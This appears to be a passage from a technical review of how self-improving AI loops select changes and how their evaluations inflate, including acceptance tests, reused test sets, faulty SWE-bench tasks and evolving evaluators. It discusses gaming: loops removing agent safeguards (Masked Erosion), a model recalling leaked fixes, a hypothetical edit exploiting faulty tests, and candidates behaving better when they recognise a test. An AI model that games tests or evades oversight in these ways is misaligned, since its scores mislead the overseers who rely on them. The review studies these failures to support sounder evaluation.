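The loops that accepted any higher score gave these averages, in points:

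| Model and task | Real gain, n = 16 | Real gain, n = 64 | Real gain, n = 256 | Inflation, n = 16 | Inflation, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 evaluation items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This reduction in the gap was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058).

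Average inflation fell more than sixfold with 16 times as many items, although that increase reduces the standard error only fourfold. The noise model predicts roughly this, because the overstatement of the winner's lead falls as 1/√n when noise dominates and as 1/n when differences in ability dominate, where n is the number of items. The agreement is only rough because the model assumes new items in every round, and these loops reused theirs.

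More items brought larger real gains only on TREC, where 256 items beat 16 in seven of eight pairs of runs for the smaller model and in all eight for the larger one. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 ± 2.2 points, and no rule or set size gained more than 3.1 points. A better test can only improve selection among the rewrites that the model produces, and few of those may have been good. GSM8K's held-out scores are also noisier, since the same starting instruction gave different results on up to 9.8 per cent of items between runs.

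The quality of the proposals mattered about as much as the size of the evaluation set. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, TREC accuracy rose by 26.1 points with 16 evaluation items. This gain was at least as large as when the smaller model wrote its own instructions and had 256 items.

Loops with a larger evaluation set still accepted some harmful rewrites, which were common after the first round. Across the four settings in the table, the loops with 16 items accepted 69 rewrites, of which 28 per cent lowered held-out accuracy. The loops with 256 items accepted 150, of which 33 per cent lowered it. But many of these losses were too small to distinguish from noise, and the share of accepted rewrites that lost at least 1.8 points fell from 19 per cent with 16 items to 11 per cent with 256.

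A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve at first, so Hu and Tang also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that an earlier run had already improved. This is probably closer to a loop that has been running for some time. With 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. The evidence is weaker than in the main study because Hu and Tang added half of the eight seeds after seeing the first results.

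Hu and Tang make no claims about recursive self-improvement, and their design would not support any. A better instruction helps the model classify questions, but it doesn't change the prompt used to write the next instruction.

### More tests or more candidates

With a fixed budget, every extra test leaves less for making and comparing candidates. GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, shows this trade-off. It rewrites an instruction after studying failures, and returns the version with the best score on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. Hu and Tang gave it 2,250 task evaluations with validation sets of three sizes:

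| Validation items | Candidates kept | TREC, reported gain | TREC, real gain | Banking77, reported gain | Banking77, real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

The real gains do not differ significantly between 16 and 256 items. The smaller set made each choice less reliable but allowed ten times as many candidates, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. With 16 items, however, GEPA's reported gain on TREC was 26.5 points higher than its real gain.

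Another optimiser, MIPROv2, writes a fixed pool of instructions and then searches among them, so using a small validation set doesn't allow it to make more proposals. On TREC, its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 validation items and 5.8 with 16, and the larger set gave the larger gain for all five seeds. The larger set also required 16 times as much evaluation. On Banking77, the 16-item version returned programs that were 1.6 points worse than the starting one, although its validation scores rose by 5 points.

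The noise model explains why the best split is hard to find by experiment. Suppose a loop can afford 800 task runs per round, candidates have pass rates near 40 per cent, and their ability varies by 3 points. The winner's expected leads over the average candidate, in points, are:

| Candidates | Tasks each | Measured lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 200 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
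| 8 | 100 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 50 | 13.4 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 25 | 21.2 | 1.8 |

Between 4 and 16 candidates, the real lead hardly changes, while the overstatement grows from 2.7 to 11.3 points. If ability varied by 9 points instead, 16 or 32 candidates would be best. In either case, an operator who chose the split by measured lead would make far too many candidates. It makes sense to lean towards fewer candidates and more tasks, because this gives up little real progress and measures that progress much more accurately. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to write candidates, which are another reason to make fewer.

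### Acceptance tests

A loop can also require stronger evidence from its existing test instead of enlarging it. *ScienceClaw* (2026) gives a small example of the trade-off, in which a change affects two validation tasks. A loose rule accepts the change if more tasks improve than get worse, and a strict rule accepts it only if both improve. If a useless change has a 10 per cent chance of improving each task and the same chance of harming it, it passes the loose rule 17 per cent of the time and the strict rule 1 per cent of the time. A useful change, with a 50 per cent chance of improving each task and a 10 per cent chance of harming it, passes the loose rule 65 per cent of the time and the strict rule 25 per cent of the time. If one proposal in ten is useful, useful changes make up 30 per cent of acceptances under the loose rule and 74 per cent under the strict rule, but the strict rule rejects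 three-quarters of the useful changes.

McNemar's test is the standard statistical test for comparing two systems on the same tasks. It counts wins (tasks that only the candidate solves) and losses (tasks that only the incumbent solves), then calculates how often a fair coin would give at least that many wins in the same number of tosses. Eight wins and no losses is convincing evidence that the candidate is better, but greedy acceptance would also accept a candidate with five wins and three losses, which is not convincing.

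*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) turns this into a betting game that can stop early. The loop starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its wealth on the candidate each time the candidate and the incumbent disagree, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. It accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the loop looks at the results. This guarantee covers each decision, not the whole run, so 100 such candidates could still produce up to five acceptances on average.

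ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that edited their own prompts, using 40 tasks to select changes and 120 fresh tasks to check each decision. In runs with no real gain available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run on GSM8K, and 72 to 100 per cent of them did not help on the fresh tasks. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance. PACE accepted almost no changes, and scores barely fell. In other runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it brought a large gain. PACE accepted only that removal, while greedy acceptance also accepted harmful changes. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in these comparisons.

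These conditions favour a cautious rule because the available gain was usually either very large or zero. Hu and Tang's TREC runs offered many moderate gains, and caution reduced the overall improvement. With 16 items, McNemar's test accepted only two changes in eight runs of the smaller model, which gained 6.3 points instead of 13.7. The larger model gained 1.8 points instead of 14.0. Another rule, which chose a candidate on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half, ended 1.6 ± 1.2 points below greedy acceptance across all four settings.

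Some rules did help with single decisions on newly drawn items. With 16 items, Hu and Tang's threshold calibrated on pilot runs beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted 8 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for greedy acceptance. With 128 items the advantage was only 0.08 points, so the choice of rule was almost irrelevant. The advantage at 16 items did not appear over whole runs, perhaps because reusing items already makes it hard to replace an incumbent that scored well by luck.

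PACE also has a limitation that more tasks can't fix. When it bets half its wealth each time, its wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63 per cent of the disagreements. If the two versions disagree on 20 per cent of tasks, this requires a true gain of more than 5.2 points. A candidate with a 2-point gain wins only 55 per cent of the disagreements and has at most about a 16 per cent chance of ever being accepted, even with unlimited tasks. ZayxShawn suggests a larger test set for small gains, but the bet would have to shrink as well. If PACE bet a tenth of its wealth each time, a candidate with a 2-point gain would typically need about 3,000 tasks.

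Two more recent studies report better results. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines a version of McNemar's test with a limit on how many already solved tasks a change may break. It achieved a higher final score than greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four language models. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, accepted edits broke 36.5 per cent of already solved tasks under greedy acceptance and none under SAGE. A rule that accepts nothing would also break none, so the final scores are better evidence.

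The other study, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), deals with errors over a whole run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a risk budget that covers every modification in a run. Gao, Qi and Cui consider that budget too conservative because it limits the chance of making even one false acceptance. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that do unacceptable harm, so it can require less evidence for a change as acceptances accumulate. With a limit of 10 per cent and an even allocation over ten rounds, a betting test would have to reach a wealth of 100 before the first acceptance, 50 after one acceptance and 33 after two.

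Across three benchmarks and two models, harmful changes made up 2.8 per cent of TRUST's acceptances, compared with 45.6 per cent for greedy acceptance. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the rules tested, at 24.8 points. Its guarantee assumes that reusing tasks inflates a bad candidate's results by no more than an amount the operator sets in advance. The operator cannot confirm this assumption from the reused tasks alone.

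These results don't necessarily contradict Hu and Tang's, because the systems, tasks and rules all differ, and a stricter rule is better when false acceptances do more harm than missed gains. The obvious next experiment would be to run SAGE or TRUST in Hu and Tang's loops, which nobody seems to have done. Until then, acceptance tests look good for avoiding damage but less certain to produce progress.

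### What more tasks cannot correct

Neither a stricter rule nor a larger set helps against a candidate that scores well on every task for the wrong reason. Suppose 16 candidates are equally able on average, with ability again varying by 3 points, and one has a trick that adds 15 points to its score but nothing to its ability. That candidate wins 59 per cent of the time with 50 tasks, 91 per cent with 200 and 99 per cent with 800, because a larger set makes it less likely that a candidate without the trick will beat it by luck. More tasks do make the trick easier for a person to notice, because a 15-point lead stands out more when the other scores are close together.

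*Masked Erosion* (2026) reports a case in which loops with more tasks did worse. The agents had redundant safeguards, so removing one did no visible harm while another still worked. Loops that tested changes on 20 tasks kept every agent protected, while loops with 40 tasks lost the protection in all six. A likely reason is that a safeguard makes the agent fail a few tasks, and the larger test detects the gain from removing it more reliably. If the safeguard doesn't affect task performance, a paired test shows no difference and the loop never accepts the removal, however many tasks it uses.

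The tasks can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark on which the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved. The auditors examined 138 of its 500 problems. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4 per cent).

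In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one problem, a Python tool must read type hints, but the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

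The auditors chose hard problems, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems are 16 per cent of all 500. These faulty problems matter little when an agent solves half the benchmark, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did on its 200 tasks, because it can still improve on many sound problems. By the time of the audit, the best published score was 80.9 per cent, which left about 96 problems unsolved, so much of any further rise would probably have to come from faulty ones.

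A test that rejects every correct solution lowers all honest scores equally, so it does not change their order. The order changes when some candidates can pass the test for another reason, such as having seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the release notes of a later version of the software, which named the parameter that the tests required. Every frontier model in the audit could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

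A self-improvement loop could exploit this without retraining its model. An edit that prompted the model to recall a project's actual fix for a bug might solve half of the 82 faulty problems, raising the score by 8.2 points. On a benchmark ten times as large with the same share of faulty problems, the gain would still be 8.2 points, and it would pass a stricter significance test.

Replacing the benchmark with a larger one did not solve the problem either. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of those are broken too and withdraws the recommendation. Some have the opposite fault, because their tests are so thin that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and an automated review did so in 4.1 per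 cent. This fault may be more harmful for selection, because it rewards agents that stop early and any candidate can benefit from it without having seen the answers.

The evaluation set size at which checking tasks becomes more useful than adding them depends on the bias. If faulty tasks exaggerate a candidate's gain by 3 points and the two versions disagree on 20 per cent of tasks, noise and bias contribute equally to the error at about 220 tasks, where the typical error is 4.2 points. Increasing the set to 800 tasks reduces the error to 3.4 points, but adding more tasks cannot bring it below 3. Halving the bias while keeping 220 tasks would also reduce the error to 3.4 points.

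## What does a fresh evaluation set reach that a larger one does not?

A larger evaluation set makes each score more precise, but a loop that keeps using the same set can still overfit to it. Once the loop has used scores on certain tasks to select versions, later versions depend partly on those tasks, so their scores on them are no longer independent evidence. A fresh set avoids this because it played no part in earlier selections.

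In an extreme case of overfitting, someone fills in 50 answer sheets at random for a test of 50 yes-or-no questions and learns only each sheet's total. They reverse every answer on the sheets that score below half, then answer each question by a majority vote of all 50 sheets. The combined sheet scores about 79 per cent on average, but its author would get only 50 per cent on new questions. If the test has 800 questions, 50 sheets yield only 58 per cent, but 800 sheets yield 79 per cent again. So a longer test delays this kind of overfitting but doesn't prevent it. A self-improvement loop overfits in a similar way as it accumulates edits that each happened to help on the same tasks.

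### Rules for reusing a test

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, protect a test by limiting what it reveals. Their algorithm uses an open set of tasks, which the developer may study, and a guarded set. When the developer asks for a candidate's score, the algorithm compares the candidate's scores on the two sets. If they agree to within a threshold, it returns the open score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the guarded tasks. Otherwise, it returns the guarded score with random noise added.

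With a threshold of 4 points, for example, a candidate that scores 52 on the open tasks and 50 on the guarded ones receives a score of 52. A candidate that scores 60 and 49 receives a score near 49. (The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold.) The second case uses up one of a limited number of corrections, and when they run out, the developer needs a new guarded set.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015) designed for machine-learning competitions, is simpler. It publishes only the best score, and changes it only when a new entry beats it by a set step. With a step of 2 points and a best score of 40, an entry that scores 41 leaves the board at 40, while one that scores 44.3 changes it to 44, the nearest multiple of 2. Most of the random answer sheets would leave the published score unchanged, so their author couldn't tell which ones to reverse.

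The number of tasks needed to keep the error within ε grows very differently under these rules. For k scores, the bounds given earlier for ImageNet amount to about ln k/ε² tasks with candidates fixed in advance, and k/ε² in the worst case with unrestricted reuse. The reusable holdout needs roughly √B · ln k/ε², where B is the number of corrections. The Ladder needs about ln k/ε³, and its guarantee covers only the published best score. For an error of 5 points and ten corrections, this gives:

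| Scores requested | Candidates fixed in advance | Unrestricted reuse | Reusable holdout | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,800 | 40,000 | 5,800 | 37,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,700 | 4 million | 12,000 | 74,000 |
| 1 million | 5,500 | 400 million | 17,000 | 110,000 |

These figures set the constants in the formulas to one and leave out smaller factors, so the growth down each column is more informative than any single entry. Even so, a loop with 50 or 800 tasks is clearly too small for any of these guarantees to be useful. The guarantees also cover the worst case, and the long reuse of ImageNet's test images did much less harm than the worst case allows. A small loop can still use the method of revealing less, for example by showing the proposer only that a candidate lost instead of its score on every task.

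SIREN, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is a method for reporting results after a search has reused its benchmark. According to Hu and Tang, it measures the optimism this reuse causes and uses held-out data to draw conclusions about the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying a system. It assumes a fixed shortlist of candidates and a stabilised way of choosing among them. A loop that is still generating candidates has no fixed shortlist, so SIREN seems better suited to evaluating a finished search than to guiding one still running.

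### When a lucky version blocks its successors

Reusing the selection set also changes which candidates a loop accepts. Suppose the incumbent's true pass rate is 40 per cent but it scored 50 by luck. A candidate with a true rate of 45 per cent will usually lose to it, unless the candidate inherits the same luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. The incumbent's luck acts as a hidden threshold that keeps out harmful changes as well as useful ones.

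In their pre-registered runs, the incumbent's inflation grew quickly in the first rounds and then more slowly. Measured relative to the starting instruction's own gap, it averaged, in points:

| Selection tasks | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The slowdown is consistent with lock-in. With 16 tasks, the measured gains from changes accepted over an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, while the noise model predicts an overstatement of 9.7 points for fresh tasks. With 64 tasks, the figures were 1.9 and 3.7. But Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause, and the result also depends on how much luck the candidates share with the incumbent.

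It is unclear how many good candidates lock-in keeps out. In exploratory runs where every candidate was scored on held-out tasks, only 1.7 per cent of candidates in rounds 11 to 20 beat the incumbent on the reused set, while 16 per cent beat it on the held-out set. This gap may overstate the loss, because most of the held-out gains were below 1.8 points, about one standard error. Only 2.3 per cent of candidates gained more than 1.8 points.

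Drawing new selection tasks every round removes the incumbent's inherited advantage. Hu and Tang tried this on question classification with 64 tasks and three random seeds. The loop accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when it reused its tasks. The share of accepted changes that were harmful was 39 per cent rather than 25, and the final real gain was 14.4 points rather than 21.3.

The trial was small, the difference in harmful changes was not significant, and the runs with fresh tasks had fewer valid candidates per round. Still, the result makes sense, because when most changes do harm, each new draw of tasks gives harmful proposals another chance to be accepted by luck. A loop that refreshes its selection set probably also needs a stricter acceptance rule, since it has given up the hidden threshold.

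### Sixty-four untouched tasks

Fresh tasks have a clearer benefit when an operator uses them only to check the result. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds on audit tasks that the loop had never used for selection. They then compared three ways of estimating the real gain: the loop's own report, audits of different sizes, and the loop's report after shrinking each winner's lead. The typical (root-mean-square) errors of the reports and audits, in points, were:

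| Estimate of the gain | Extra task runs | 16 selection tasks | 64 selection tasks | 256 selection tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own report | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Audit on 16 tasks | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 tasks | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 tasks | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

For a loop with 16 selection tasks, the 64-task audit adds a tenth to the runs needed to score candidates and cuts the error by almost two-thirds. It also removes the average overstatement of 10.8 points. Shrinking the leads needs no extra runs but leaves a typical error of 10.7 points.

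With 256 selection tasks, the loop's own report overstates the gain by only 1.8 points on average and is more accurate than the 64-task audit. An audit set therefore has to be large enough for its noise to be smaller than the bias it removes. Even the 5.7-point error is nearly as large as the average real gain in those runs, which was 6.2 points, so the audit is more informative about a group of runs than about a single run.

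An audit set also becomes less reliable when its results are used to make choices. Suppose an operator runs ten loops with equal real gains, audits each on its own 64 tasks, and publishes the best result. If each audit has an error of 5.7 points, the published result will overstate the gain by nearly 9 points on average. Using the audit to decide when to stop or which version to restore has a similar effect. The operator can look at the audit as often as they like, as long as the results don't affect what they do to the loop.

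### Using fresh tests to find the fault

New tasks of the same kind show when a score was due to luck, but they don't expose faults like agent 114's disabled detector. To find that kind of fault, the operator has to change something else about the test.

| What is new | Goodhart effect it can expose | What else could explain a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Items of the same kind | Regressional | The new items are harder, or edits contain answers to the old ones |
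| Kinds of task | Extremal | The system has learned a real but specialised skill |
| The measure of the outcome | Causal | The second measure values something different |
| The setting, so that it passes for ordinary use | Adversarial | Ordinary work differs from the test tasks |

Here too, the operator should compare gains and not just final scores. Changing one thing at a time also helps. If the new test has different tasks, a different scorer and a different setting, a gap shows that something is wrong but not what to repair.

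Even a clean comparison needs many tasks. With 200 old and 200 new tasks, and two versions that disagree on 20 per cent of them, the standard error is about 3.2 points for each measured gain and 4.5 points for the difference between the gains. A test of this size could fail to distinguish an overstatement of up to about 9 points from chance, so a small gap between the gains is weak evidence that the loop is sound.

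Running the winner again on the old tasks takes little extra work. If its score falls to the level of its score on the new tasks, the original score was probably high largely because of one lucky run. If the score stays high, either the old tasks happen to suit the winner or its edits contain something specific to them, such as a stored answer. Reading the edits can often show which. Stored answers are a causal Goodhart effect, even though new tasks of the same kind expose them.

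For the causal effect in general, the second measure must not depend on anything the candidate might have altered. Testing AIDE²'s GPU kernels inside real training loops is a good example. A second language model that reads the same agent-written report would be much worse, because the same wording could mislead it.

Testing for the adversarial effect requires tasks that a candidate cannot tell from ordinary use. An operator can present each task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the results. A candidate might perform 10 points better whenever it recognises a test. If it always recognises the obvious version and recognises the disguised one 60 per cent of the time, the expected difference between versions is only 4 points. If the two versions give different results on 20 per cent of tasks, the operator would need about 970 tasks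 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If the candidate recognises both versions every time, the expected difference is zero, so the comparison can reveal conditional behaviour but can't rule it out.

### What transfers to other tasks

In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, agents that had evolved on one benchmark were also tested on another with a different kind of task. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing a solution in one file, while SWE-bench issues may require changes to several. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, close to the 30.7 per cent scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Zhang and colleagues found much less transfer in the other direction. The best agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent and 50.0 per cent for the agent evolved on SWE-bench.

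They conclude that the improvements reflect general skill. The first result supports this well, but the second adds little. If they used the same 200 SWE-bench tasks as in the main run, the gain is nine tasks, or about one standard error, treating the two scores as independent. Weak transfer doesn't necessarily mean that the Polyglot score had stopped tracking ability, since writing one file is a narrower skill than repairing a large project. The Polyglot run also tested its agents with a different language model, o3-mini, so some of its changes may suit that model better.

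Zhang and colleagues also put new models inside the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of 200 tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. The changes clearly did not depend on the quirks of one model. But testing a new model on old tasks removes only the luck of particular runs, so tasks that happened to suit the agent could still have inflated these figures.

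A transfer test can also reveal losses that do not show up on the target benchmark. In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let an agent retrain its own language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and rewrite the code around it over up to ten three-hour rounds. Each updated agent carried out the next round. In the runs below, the agent had an open goal or a broad one, such as better use of knowledge, and received no benchmark feedback. The scores, in per cent, come from four tests: GPQA Diamond (198 science questions), AIME (30 competition problems), Terminal-Bench (89 command-line tasks) and SimpleQA (500 factual questions).

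| Version | GPQA Diamond | AIME | Terminal-Bench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Open goal | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning goal | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Tool-use goal | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge goal | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

Someone who followed only SimpleQA in the knowledge run would have seen steady progress, from 82 to 85 to 88 per cent, while the score on science questions ended 12.2 points lower. Qu and colleagues also ran each goal with two stronger outside models improving the agent. All 12 runs ended below the starting agent on at least one benchmark, and 25 of the 48 scores fell.

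Many of these changes could be noise. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and even the 12.2-point loss is only about two and a half standard errors on a cautious estimate. A change that large could happen once by chance among 48 comparisons.

Unlike a loop that keeps the highest scorer, RSI-Env accepted any valid update that would run, whatever its score, so the losses came from the changes themselves and from the agent's own judgement of them. In a further run, the agent had SimpleQA as its named target and could ask for its scores on it, yet its accuracy fell from 82.0 to 65.6 per cent, a drop far too large for chance. An operator who sees a benchmark score fall should therefore consider a plain mistake before suspecting that the loop has over-optimised its score.

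### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

A loop can also replace its evaluator during the search. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine to do this. Its name refers to the hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each entry in the archive is a shared workspace with agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge their work, and another agent that edits the code of both.

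The search runs in epochs. During an epoch, the system judges every agent with one frozen evaluator, so scores stay comparable. It also evolves challengers to that evaluator and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers or human verdicts. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor.

"Better" here means having a higher cautious estimate of accuracy, such as the 5th percentile of the plausible values given the results. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64, and one that is right on 80 of 100 gets 0.73. Using this estimate makes it harder for a challenger to win through a few lucky verdicts.

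After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the rest, such as results from executable tests. It judges old work again only when the search returns to it. If the old scores remained, they would outweigh the new ones. When the system kept them, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above). The system also spaces checkpoints increasingly far apart to limit repeated judging. If each epoch ends at twice the evaluation count of the previous one, judging all the old work again at every checkpoint takes at most twice the total budget.

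The main test used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and agents built on GPT-6 Astra. An evolving code reviewer judged each patch alongside the benchmark's own tests. On held-out tasks at low reasoning effort, the best coder passed 82.1 per cent, against 75.0 for the best coder from a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. The same model in a simple agent passed 68.8 per cent. At high effort, the two evolved coders passed 85.7 and 82.1 per cent respectively, so the lead shrank from 7.1 to 3.6 points.

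The evidence for an advantage is only suggestive. All the published pass rates fit a total of 112 attempts, which would make the main result 92 passes against 84, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors if the attempts are independent. Iacob and colleagues also ran each DeepSWE search only once. The new system adds a reviewer and lets it evolve, so this comparison alone can't show which change helped. The new system's lead was smaller on Polyglot, at 71.7 against 69.9 per cent, though its search used fewer tokens.

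An evolving evaluator may matter more where no test exists. On Olympiad proofs, graders anchored to human marks judged the work of evolving provers. A panel of three graders gave the best prover an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the grader that had evolved in the same search as the prover, the prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08. The prover's lead therefore depended on that grader, which a more independent measure should reveal.

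The paper-writing result holds up better. Four automated reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of the evolved writer's papers on average, against 21.8 per cent for the baseline at a similar search cost. Without the system's own reviewer, the averages are 42.0 and 25.7 per cent. But one reviewer accepted 2 per cent of the evolved writer's papers and another accepted 81 per cent. All four also ran on the same language model, so they may share its biases.

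The system can change tasks as well as evaluators at an epoch boundary. In one experiment, agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and later epochs put a growing obstacle in its path. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that could jump, a skill they had not trained for, compared with three of the five searches that kept the original task. With only five searches per group, this is weak evidence that changing the task can steer a search away from solutions that suit only one version of it.

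### What happens to the anchor

Replacing evaluators moves the problem of reuse to the anchor. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every estimated accuracy is within η of the true accuracy on the anchor, a new evaluator can be at most 2η less accurate there than the one it replaces. If η is 3 points, the most it can lose is 6 points. The proof covers only accuracy on the anchor's own examples, so it doesn't rule out an evaluator that happens to be more accurate on those examples than on others.

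The winner's curse applies here as it does to agents. If an anchor has 200 examples and 20 equally good challengers are each right about 80 per cent of the time, the top scorer will be expected to score about 5.3 percentage points above the average, assuming independent errors. The winner can then block better challengers at later checkpoints, just as a lucky incumbent does.

The design slows this down because replacements are rare and the agent that edits the code sees results only from separate training examples. Information about the anchor therefore leaks mainly through which versions survive. The Ladder limits leakage in a similar way. An operator could also set aside labelled examples and score each newly promoted evaluator on them once. With 64 such examples the standard error is 5 points, so the operator would have to average over several promotions before concluding that the anchor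 had worn out.

An anchor can also fail without overfitting, when the agents' work stops resembling the examples in it. The anchor for the paper reviewers was a set of human-written papers with known decisions. The baseline's reviewer, chosen for its accuracy on such papers, accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Adding more human-written papers, even fresh ones, would not have corrected this.

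Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting the machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of both machine-written and human-written papers, and agreed with 80 per cent of the human decisions. But equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, and the method rewards rejecting a good machine-written paper as much as a bad one. The reviewer was also too strict with human-written papers, accepting 32 per cent of a set in which half had been successful.

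To correct an anchor like this, people would have to keep labeling some of the current agents' work as the agents change. In this experiment, no human reviewer saw any of the generated papers.
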